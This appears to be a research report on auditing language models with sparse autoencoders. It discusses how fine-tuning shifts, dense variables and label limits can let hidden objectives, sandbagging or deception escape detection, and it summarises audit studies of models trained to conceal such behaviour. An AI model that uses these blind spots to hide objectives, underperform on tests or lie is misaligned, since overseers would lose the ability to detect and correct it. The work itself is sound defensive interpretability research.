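In a typical SAE audit, auditors run the model on a set of prompts and encode its activations at one layer. They pick the most active latents, or those whose activity differs most between two sets of prompts, and read their labels. Another language model has usually written these labels from example texts. The auditors then form a hypothesis and test it, for instance by talking to the model.

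Encoding can already hide a constant shift. Suppose fine-tuning adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activation on every token. An SAE trained on the changed model can give every latent the same value as before if its biases become

$$b'_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + v, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,v$$

The encoder then computes $W_{\text{enc}}(x+v) + b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}v = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$, as it did before the shift, so auditors who read only the latents can't detect $v$. The decoder adds $v$ back, so the reconstruction error doesn't change, and neither does the sparsity penalty.

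Fine-tuning often does something close to this. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They measured what the extra weights in one layer added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the added vectors lay along one line. On most tasks, training a single fixed vector worked at least as well as LoRA. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics, where fixed vectors came close to full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset.

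A fixed vector can even produce behaviour that depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained one to make the model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the vector to every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still chose correctly almost every time on prompts like those in training. They suggest the vector changes what the last token attends to, so it picks up information from the trigger when there is one. But they added the vector only at the last token before the answer, and a bias cannot fully absorb a shift that is present on only some tokens.

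Auditors often use an SAE trained on the original model, so the SAE's biases cannot adapt to the shift. $v$ then changes the score of latent $i$ by $w_i \cdot v$, where $w_i$ is the latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. A latent that points along $v$ may become active on nearly every token, and any part of $v$ that matches no latent goes into the reconstruction error. Auditors can then see the shift unless they skip dense latents.

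Some audit tools come close to filtering out dense latents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, took the 50 most active latents at each token and had a language model discard those that seemed low-level or syntactic. This filter does not use density, but it would probably remove many dense latents, such as those for commas or position in a sentence. A second filter discarded every token whose latents shared no theme. The researchers chose its strictness by checking which level left the most useful evidence on 12 development models, so it does seem to remove noise.

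Comparing two sets of prompts has a similar effect. A latent that is equally active in both sets cancels out, which removes much that is irrelevant but also any variable that stays constant throughout the audit.

Labels are another weak point because they are often based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly. Suppose a latent covers the positive side of a normally distributed variable. In a sample of a million tokens, its top 20 examples are all more than 4.1 standard deviations above zero, but half the tokens that activate it are less than 0.7 standard deviations above zero. A label based on the top 20 may be accurate for those tokens but give almost no information about the rest. Smith and colleagues reduce this problem by also giving the labelling model examples from the rest of the range.

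They also argue that the usual way of averaging label quality hides bad dense latents. If latent $i$ has activation density $p_i$ and interpretability score $s_i$, the usual average over $n$ latents and their frequency-weighted alternative are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

A dictionary of 10,000 latents might have 9,980 that are active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.8 for interpretability, and 20 that are active on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The usual average score is 0.80, but the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.45, because nobody can interpret half of the latents active on a typical token. The weighted average is closer to what an auditor would experience.

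In SAEs for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the usual average showed no clear pattern, but the weighted average fell as L0 rose in nearly all designs. The exception was an SAE with an extra penalty on dense latents. Its weighted average started to rise again at high L0, and Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

Finally, auditors who look only at latents never see what the SAE left in its reconstruction error.

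### Variables that might matter for safety

The best-documented candidate for a safety-relevant dense variable is a direction that tracks how closely a chat model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, and the researchers averaged the model's activations over each character's answers. In all three models, the main direction of variation among the characters ran from fantastical figures to professional roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's default persona was close to the professional end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default persona minus the average for the characters.

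A model's position on this axis partly predicts harmful behaviour. In one experiment, models first answered a harmless question in character and then received a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The direction in which a persona differs from the assistant also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

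To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues stopped activations from falling below a minimum value $\tau$ along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the axis scaled to unit length. If $\tau$ is 5, the rule adds $3v$ to an activation whose value along the axis is 2 and leaves one whose value is 7 unchanged. Applying the rule at several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training, with no loss on tests of ability.

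The axis is plausibly a dense direction, because a model has some persona on every token. The components of the persona space together account for 19 to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary assistant responses. However, Lu and colleagues averaged over whole answers and trained no SAEs, so they did not measure how the value along the axis changes from token to token or whether any latent tracks it. An SAE could represent a single direction with one antipodal pair of latents, but an auditor might have trouble noticing it. In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed within their normal range on the axis, so the SAE's bias could absorb much of the value. The models moved away from the assistant end mainly in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI, and an audit without such prompts would miss the change.

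Confidence is another candidate, since Sun and colleagues found dense latents in Gemma-2-2B that regulate it. A model that hides its abilities might do so partly by becoming less certain of correct answers, but the idea that it would use these directions is only conjecture.

There is less evidence that awareness of being tested is dense. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites studies in which advanced models behave differently during evaluations. If a model represented "this is a test" throughout a conversation, that representation would be rare in general text but present on almost every token of an audit. An SAE might have a good sparse latent for it, but auditors who used only test prompts would see the latent always on and have nothing to compare it with.

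One of their results shows what such a latent could look like. In an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, the most active latent on a set of capability tests had a label about explaining why the assistant cannot fulfil an unethical request. The model did not openly refuse anything in these tests, and the latent was not among the top 20 on ordinary chat prompts. The latent evidently responds to something about the tests, but we can't tell what from its label.

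### Finding hidden behaviours

The best-known success for SAEs in an audit comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that grade its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

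This is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. But the teams differed in more than their tools, so the result does not show how much SAEs contributed. Marks later said that searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs.

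AuditBench allows a fairer comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or constant flattery. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with ten guesses.

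With ordinary chat alone, at least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which automatically generated many unfinished texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. They did help in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues highlight, a model that criticised proposed laws on AI:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
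|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words | 14 |
| Automated prefilling, which supplies the first words of many answers | 15 |
| Automated text completion | 15 |

The SAE showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about specific policies. The behaviour concerns a recognisable topic that is rare in general text, and an SAE should represent such topics well.

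The SAE's failures had several causes. In one case, the agent failed to use evidence that was available to it. The model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No tool based on the model's activations helped find this behaviour. The SAE tool always collected activations from the same 50 generic prompts, which probably never triggered the behaviour. Latents for the behaviour could therefore have been missing from the results even if the dictionary contained them.

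All 56 models were also fine-tuned versions of the model the SAE was trained on, so the SAE had no latent for anything that fine-tuning created. A constant shift could matter here, because Sheshadri and colleagues used LoRA, as Wang and colleagues did. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't measure how much of each behaviour came from such a shift.

Comparing common behaviours with rare ones is a poor way to detect an effect of density, because we cannot tell from a behaviour's frequency whether the variable behind it is dense. A dense variable is most worrying if its visible effects are rare. Common and rare behaviours can also differ in how easy they are to find without an SAE. Flattery affects almost every answer, whereas special treatment of Anthropic staff is rare. The agent could easily find flattery through ordinary chat, which left little for an SAE to add.

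### Models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, one team prepared five models for a second team to audit. Some of the models deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless, but some had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours of looking for the sandbagging models, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models as well, they got two right.

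The auditors did not use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers applied a public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, the two sandbagging models, which both derive from that Llama model. By then they knew which models were sandbagging. The most active latents included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, and latents like these were more prominent than in the original model. Even so, the researchers were "largely divided" on how much SAEs would have helped. The original model's refusal latent could easily have led to a false accusation.

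One latent is close to an example of a miss caused by a constant shift. The latent, labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active in Cedar on the tests than on ordinary chat. But it was not among the most active latents, so auditors who looked only at those would have missed it. On ordinary chat, its value was about 1 unit lower in Cedar than in the original model, and it stood out on the tests only after the researchers corrected for this difference. The auditors in the game could not have made this correction because they had no access to the original model. The latent's activity was also only weakly related to how much Cedar was underperforming.

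This shows that ranking latents by strength can miss a latent whose baseline has shifted. The result is not evidence about density, because Taylor and colleagues do not report how often the latent was active, and a sparse latent can also have a shifted baseline.

Results from linear probes suggest that sparsity was not the main obstacle with Oak. A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations, and it can use a direction whether or not it is dense. Probes for deception correctly flagged Cedar on many tests but missed Oak, as did probes trained specifically on sandbagging. Oak sandbagged on only one set of tests. The researchers had trained the sandbagging probes on text from a smaller model that was underperforming as instructed, so Oak may represent its behaviour differently.

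### Labels about deception

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents labeled as related to deception are active when a model lies. The study put each of 38 models in a late round of a party game in which the model secretly leads one side and other players demand to know its allegiance. Every model lied at least once, though some played only a few times.

The researchers then checked five relevant latents from Gemma Scope. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active during the lies. The other four, with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "misinformation in news contexts", were inactive in most examples. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B down or up, but this did not stop the lies. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

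The labels most likely caused the first failure. A latent that is active on news stories about misinformation represents a topic, and a model can lie without discussing lying. Nothing in the experiment suggests that these four latents were dense or that a dense component contained the missing signal. The steering result is harder to explain. The model might use some other variable, sparse or dense, when it lies, or many variables together.

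In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and looked at overall patterns of latent activity. They gave Llama models 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. The patterns clearly separated cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. But the latents that differed most concerned trade execution code, securities regulation and quantity fields in structured data, so they may reflect the content and format of the prompts or answers more than any decision to break the rules.

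Sparse latents can also fail to activate for reasons unrelated to density. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) excludes latents that activate too rarely to study and latents that are often inactive on shortened versions of their own example texts. Together, these criteria removed 51% of the latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that the concept in its label is absent.

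A direct comparison suggests that SAEs keep most of the information about deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers to detect deception from the activations of Gemma-2-27B and from SAE latents at the same layer. The classifiers trained on latents did as well or slightly worse on most datasets, and some did better on prompts that pressed the model to do harm. If a dense component held most of the signal and the SAE lost it, they should have done much worse. The result covers one layer of one model, and the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of deception, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

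### Harmful requests

Smith and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison between SAEs and probes, using both to recognise prompts with harmful intent from the activations of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar tricks to get around the model's safety training, as well as harmless prompts that looked harmful.

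A linear probe on the activations had an AUC above 0.999 even on new kinds of prompts. The best single latent did not fit even the training prompts well. A classifier using about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones.

Training data caused part of the gap between the best single latent and the probe. The original SAE was trained on general text, and fine-tuning it on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

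Marks doubts that the experiment tests SAEs at all. He argues that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier using a few of its latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Similarly, one explanation Smith and colleagues consider is that harmful intent, as these datasets define it, may not be a simple function of a few concepts.

It could instead depend on many weak cues, which would be a kind of density, but the classifier's performance is evidence against an extreme version of this. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differed by 0.2 standard deviations on each of 500 independent latents. All 500 together would give an AUC of 0.999, but any 20 would give only 0.74. The actual classifier did far better than that with 20 latents on familiar prompts, so a few latents must carry most of the relevant information on those prompts.

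Smith and colleagues ran another test that avoids Marks's objection because it doesn't limit the number of latents. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions and compared it with one trained on the original activations. On familiar prompts, the reconstruction probe's AUC was only about 0.002 lower. On new prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with one fine-tuned on chat. The SAE therefore loses information that helps recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar settings, and fine-tuning closes only about a fifth of the gap.

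This is the best evidence in these studies that the unread reconstruction error matters for safety. The lost information could be dense, but it could also be rare features missing from the dictionary or the result of encoder mistakes. Smith and colleagues did not separate these causes. Partly because of these results, their team lowered the priority of SAE research, although they still consider SAEs useful for exploration.

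### How to test density by itself

A direct test would implant the same hidden behaviour in three versions of one model. In each version, a hidden variable would trigger the behaviour on 1% of tokens:

- In the sparse version, the variable is zero on all other tokens.
- In the one-dimensional dense version, it has some value on every token and triggers the behaviour only above a threshold.
- In the many-dimensional version, 50 directions vary on every token, and the trigger is a weighted sum of all 50.

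The training would need an extra objective to make the model store the variable in the intended form.

The experiment should set the sparse variable's strength in two ways, once to match the dense variable's highest values and once to match its variance, because each choice favours one of the two variables. If the dense variable is normally distributed with a variance of 1, the highest 1% of its values average about 2.7. A sparse variable that takes the value 2.7 on 1% of tokens has a variance of only 0.07, so an SAE gains much less by representing it. To match the dense variable's variance, the sparse one would need a value of about 10, which would make it much easier to notice whenever it is active.

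Researchers would then train a separate SAE on each version's activations, so that poor transfer from another model could not explain a miss. All three SAEs would have the same dictionary size and L0. Auditors who don't know the behaviour would use the SAEs to look for it. Researchers would also use a linear probe, trained with knowledge of the trigger, to check that the variable is equally easy to read in all three versions.

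If auditors did worse on the dense versions while the probe did equally well on all three, density would be the likely cause. Giving some auditors the SAE's biases, dense latents or reconstruction error as well would show which of these contained the variable. AuditBench's 16 runs per model would be too few. About 58 runs per version are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 50% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. The test should also cover several behaviours, in case one of them suits SAEs.

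As an easier first step, researchers could use the harmful-intent data, adding the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error back separately to see which one restores the probe's accuracy on new prompts. This would narrow down the causes but not settle which one is responsible, because rare missing features and dense structure can both appear in the linear part.

### Discovering problems and ruling them out

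Defenders of SAEs say many of these tests measure the wrong thing. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish acting on a known concept from discovering an unknown one. Recognising harmful intent involves a known concept, because the researchers choose it in advance and can train a probe for it. Finding out what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers, requires discovery. A probe cannot help until someone has a concept to look for, whereas an SAE supplies a list of candidates.

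In Smith and colleagues' own work, for example, a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected the data before their main comparison, so the SAE may have helped the probe outperform it. They add that simpler methods can also find such flaws.

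The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones explains many of the negative results for SAEs, but not the AuditBench result. The AuditBench agent did not know what it was looking for, so its task was discovery, yet SAEs still helped little. Filtering, generic prompts and a weak investigator may explain why. Peng and colleagues make a good case that discovery is the right use for SAEs, but that doesn't mean SAEs are better at it than other tools.

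An SAE can be useful for discovery even if its dictionary is incomplete. The agent that saw latents about AI governance could check its suspicion by questioning the model, whatever else the SAE had missed. Using an SAE to show that a model has no hidden objective is much more demanding. Marks calls the hope for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts "enumerative safety", and accepts that people who relied on it have good reason to be disappointed. He always expected that interpretability, if useful at all, would be vague and approximate.

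Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and their method finds half of all such objectives and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability only to about 5%. If the method finds 90% of them, a clean result lowers it to about 1%. The auditors therefore need to know how often their method detects the kind of objective that worries them. If SAE audits tend to miss dense variables, a detection rate measured on objectives with sparse representations will make a clean result look more reassuring than it is.

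Regulators increasingly want evidence that models lack certain properties. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and argue that many of them assume things that testers cannot verify, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can't establish this, because a model hiding an objective can give the same answers as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu don't think interpretability can verify such claims by itself yet either. They propose that developers give outside testers enough access to use linear probes, compare a model before and after training, and perform activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. None of these methods requires the model's representations to be sparse.

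## Dictionaries that give the dense part its own term

Researchers can account for dense structure while keeping a dictionary, either by adding a second term that doesn't have to be sparse or by changing what a dictionary entry can represent. Some of these designs lower the reconstruction error, and others find latents that match labelled concepts more often. With all of them, researchers must still interpret the dense part by other means.

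### Splitting a matrix in two

The idea of separating dense from sparse structure is older than SAEs. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, studied data matrices that are the sum of a low-rank matrix $L$ and a sparse matrix $S$. A matrix has low rank if a few directions are enough to build all its columns. In surveillance video with one frame per column, the background hardly changes, so it has low rank. People walking past change only a few pixels, so they form the sparse part. To separate the two parts of a matrix $M$, Candès and colleagues minimise

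$$\|L\|_* + \lambda \|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L + S = M$$

Here $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$. The nuclear norm $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, which measure how far the matrix extends along each of its independent directions. Penalizing the nuclear norm favors an $L$ with few independent directions, much as the L1 penalty favors an $S$ with few non-zero entries.

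The split isn't always unique. A matrix with a single non-zero entry is both sparse and low-rank, so it could belong to either part. Candès and colleagues therefore require the low-rank part to be spread over many rows and columns, and the non-zero entries of the sparse part to be scattered at random. For an $n \times n$ matrix, setting $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ then recovers both parts exactly with probability close to 1, for ranks up to about $n/(\log n)^2$ and even if a fixed fraction of the entries in $S$ are non-zero. Massive activations violate these conditions because they occur in only a few coordinates of a few tokens. They also lie on one line, so they could belong to either part.

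Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes (2012), in *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing*, used robust PCA to remove the low-rank part of natural image patches, then learned 4,096 sparse coding filters on the rest. The filters were smaller and more local than without this step, whereas removing ordinary principal components left them large and wavy. But natural images don't meet the conditions of robust PCA's recovery theorem, and different values of $\lambda$ gave different splits.

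Robust PCA also fits language models poorly, because it is designed to recover a part with few non-zero entries. The sparse part of a residual stream activation is a sum of a few dictionary directions, and such a sum has almost no zero entries. *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices* (2012) extends the theory to sparse sums of dictionary directions, but only for a dictionary known in advance. *A Dictionary Based Generalization of Robust PCA* (2019) also assumes a known dictionary, and its guarantee depends on how much the dictionary overlaps with the low-rank part.

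The closest theory to an SAE with a dense term comes from Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*. They write a single vector as $y = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is dense and $u$ has $s$ non-zero entries. If $A$, $B$ and the positions of the non-zero entries are known, the split into $Ax$ and $Bu$ is unique whenever the two subspaces involved share no direction. One condition that guarantees this is

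$$s < \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}\,\mu}$$

where $r$ is the number of dense dimensions and $\mu$ is the largest overlap between the basis vectors of the two subspaces. With two dense dimensions and an overlap of 0.05, up to 14 dictionary entries can be active. The true limit is usually much higher.

An SAE has to learn $A$ and $B$ as well as $x$ and $u$. The sparse dictionary can then include the dense directions, as ordinary SAEs do with antipodal pairs, or the dense term can capture sparse features.

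### Two dense variables and a sparse remainder

In a toy model, every activation contains two dense variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which are independent and standard normal. It also contains exactly three of 100 sparse features, each with the value 2. All 102 directions are perpendicular:

$$x = s_1 u_1 + s_2 u_2 + 2\,(f_i + f_j + f_k)$$

A plain SAE needs an antipodal pair for each dense variable, so it has 104 latents, five of which are active on every token. An SAE with a rank-two linear path computes

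$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + P x, \qquad P = u_1 u_1^\top + u_2 u_2^\top$$

The path $Px$ copies the two dense variables directly from the activation, and the latents only have to represent the three sparse features.

If only three latents can be active, a plain TopK SAE with these directions keeps the three largest of the five values. The expected error is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\min(s^2, 4)] \approx 1.84$, where $s$ is a standard normal variable. The two dense variables contribute 2 to the average squared length of an activation, so the error is nearly as large as if the SAE ignored them.

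| Design | Dictionary entries | Active latents for an exact reconstruction | Squared error with three active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 104 | 5 | 1.84 |
| SAE with signed latents | 102 | 5 | 1.84 |
| SAE with a rank-two linear path | 100 | 3 | 0 |

A larger sparsity budget makes the split between the dense and sparse parts less certain. With three active latents, the linear path is best used to cover the dense plane. With five, it could equally well copy two of the sparse features, such as French text and security holes in code, while antipodal pairs of latents represent the dense variables. The reconstruction would still be exact, but the dictionary would lose two interpretable features.

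If the path's rank is too low, some dense variables remain in the dictionary. If it is too high, the path can absorb sparse features, and at full rank it could copy the whole activation, leaving nothing for the latents to reconstruct.

### Skip transcoders

A transcoder can have a full-rank linear path because it predicts a feed-forward layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added such a path to make a skip transcoder:

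$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Near a given input, a feed-forward layer with ReLU units acts like a linear map of fairly high rank. A transcoder with 32 active latents can only approximate this map with one of rank 32 or less. Adding $W_{\text{skip}}$ removes this limit.

They compared the designs by how much the language model's prediction loss rose when each one replaced the layer's output:

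| Model | Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | not tested | 1.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder did best in every case. Small differences may be partly noise, since the plain transcoder did worse with 64 active latents than with 32. The linear path improved the predictions but not the latents. On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, descriptions of the latents were 74.6% accurate for the SAE, 85.4% for the transcoder and 86.4% for the skip transcoder, so nearly all of the gain over the SAE came from predicting the layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the output. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopts skip transcoders for the same reasons.

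The skip path probably didn't take over the dense latents. Paulo and colleagues found no significant difference in activation density between SAE latents and skip transcoder latents. They suggest that the path handles the linear part of what the layer computes, which may differ from the dense part of its input. They didn't analyse $W_{\text{skip}}$, a matrix with about 5.3 million entries for Gemma-2-2B.

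Indirect evidence suggests that a linear path would help SAEs on the residual stream. Engels and colleagues predicted part of the reconstruction error with linear maps, which were in effect linear paths fitted after training. But these maps had no limit on their rank, and much of what they recovered was probably rare sparse features.

### Signed latents

A signed latent can be positive or negative, so a single dictionary entry can replace each antipodal pair that Sun and colleagues found. *AbsTopK* derives signed latents from classical sparse coding. One step of a standard search for the best code, starting from all zeros, is a matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off. If the code can have at most $k$ nonzero values and none can be negative, the cut-off is TopK. If negative values are also allowed, the cut-off keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero.

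Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, who proposed the design, tested it on four language models and found lower reconstruction errors than with TopK at most sparsity levels. One latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. In a steering test on Qwen3-4B, they compared how well each design made the model resist harmful requests and how much general knowledge it kept:

| Steering method (layer 18) | Safety score | Knowledge score |
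|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 77.3 |
| TopK latent | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| Signed latent | 81.3 | 75.9 |
| Difference between averages of labelled examples | 80.6 | 75.8 |

The advantage over TopK is small, and the better reconstruction may not be robust, since *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports a contrary result. Signed latents also don't reduce the number of active latents, as the toy model shows.

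A signed dictionary could also be harder to read. A model in superposition may store two unrelated rare features in opposite directions, as in the example $h = f_1 - f_2$ at the start of this report. A signed dictionary could represent both with one entry. That entry would look like a scale with two ends, although the model has no such scale.

### Whitening and the length of an activation

Dense directions often have a large variance, which gives them an advantage when latents compete to be active. The PC1 bypass removes one such direction. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, instead rescale every direction to have the same variance:

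$$x_{\text{white}} = D^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \bar{x})$$

The columns of $E$ are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances. The SAE encodes and decodes the whitened activation, and the method reverses the whitening before calculating the error. High-variance directions therefore still count for more in the error, but their latents are no longer favored over others simply because of the directions' size.

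In the toy model, whitening hardly changes the dense variables, which already have a variance of 1. An active sparse feature now lies about 5.7 standard deviations above its average, so TopK with three active latents almost always picks the three sparse features. The error rises from 1.84 to 2, but the latents represent the sparse features more reliably.

The results on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B fit this pattern. Whitening raised the accuracy of predicting a concept from one latent of a TopK SAE from 0.754 to 0.809, but lowered the variance explained from 0.837 to 0.794. SAEs with an L1 penalty changed by similar amounts, and their score for removing misleading correlations, such as that between gender and profession, rose from 0.176 to 0.271. TopK SAEs scored 0.311 on that task without whitening and did not improve with it. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that whitening makes the SAE use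 part of its capacity on directions that contain only noise.

The length of an activation is another quantity present on every token. A latent's score is a dot product, so it grows with the activation's length even if the direction stays the same. Most transformer layers remove this length by normalising their input. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with a score proportional to

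$$\|x\|^a \cos(x, w_i)$$

plus a bias, where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $a$ is learned. An ordinary SAE corresponds to $a = 1$. On Qwen3-8B, training settled at $a \approx 0.26$, and the accuracy of predicting a concept from one latent rose from 0.667 to 0.808 with no loss in variance explained. The ordinary SAE's latents without a counterpart in the new one were 22 times as active on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest. Many of its entries therefore seem to have measured length instead of content.

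Both improvements were measured largely by how well a single latent predicts a concept, but SAEs with frozen random directions did as well as trained ones on this test.

### Slow context and fast surprises

Another approach defines the dense part by how predictable it is. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an ordinary SAE treats every token separately, although neighbouring activations have much in common. In their measurements, the 500 preceding activations explained up to 80% of an activation's variance, whereas 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would explain about 22%. The number of dimensions in which activations vary also grew with position in the text, but a TopK SAE allows the same number of active features at every position.

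Their design, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation at token $t$ into two parts:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens, with no limit on how many entries are active. A normal sparse encoder then maps what is left to the novel code $z_{n,t}$. Both codes use the same dictionary $D$.

On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the design explained 79% of the variance on web text, about as much as a good SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 66%. Much of the predictable part must therefore be nearly constant, and an ordinary SAE can supply a constant through its decoder bias.

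The better argument for the design is that the predictable code reveals structure that SAEs scatter over many latents. It grouped the tokens of a story by event, while SAE codes grouped them mostly by word. In chat conversations, it separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly as the conversation went on. In another test, Gemma read a random walk through a made-up network of nine words. Editing the predictable code made the model continue as if it were at a different word for four of the nine, which no other code allowed.

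However, a slow variable is not always dense. Whether a text is in French hardly changes from token to token, so the predictable part may absorb this feature even though a sparse latent represents it well. A dense direction that controls the model's confidence would probably stay in the novel part, because confidence can change at every token. A persona that drifts during a conversation is a better candidate for the predictable part.

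Training can also fail. In Llama models, the novel part often took over and left the predictable part useless, until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. At a layer about 80% of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated, perhaps because later layers discard context they don't need to predict the next token.

### Regions with their own dimensions

Some variables are dense only within one subject, like furriness and size in the thought experiment about drawing animals. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space of activations into regions and give each its own set of directions. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, models an activation in region $k$ as

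$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, $z_k$ holds ten coordinates, all of which can be non-zero, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. With 32,000 regions, this amounts to 352,000 vectors. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers film and book genres, and its directions separate fantasy, television and detective stories.

The clearest evidence for the local directions comes from a multiple-choice task. The goal was to find the part of Gemma-2-2B's activation that tracks the position of the correct answer, then edit that part to change the model's answer. The method scored 80%, but only 39% when it used the region centres without the local directions. SAEs scored 65%, and a supervised method scored 92%. The centres alone were enough for another task, finding which continent a city is in.

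Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of their decomposition was interpretable, versus 29% for SAEs, but the two figures are hard to compare because they come from different tests. People evaluated the regions by judging whether an activation's neighbours shared a concept that distant points lacked. A language model evaluated the SAEs by judging whether each latent's existing description fitted the text.

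Using more regions doesn't necessarily capture dense variables better. In Gemma, when there were more regions, a larger share of them were narrow, often covering a single word, much as a larger SAE might learn a feature for "fat giraffe". The method also has to relearn a variable that matters everywhere, such as position in the text, in every region. And because it assigns each activation mainly to one region, it can't easily combine a region for French with one for giraffes. *Through the LENS* (2026) applies the same approach to models that process both images and text.

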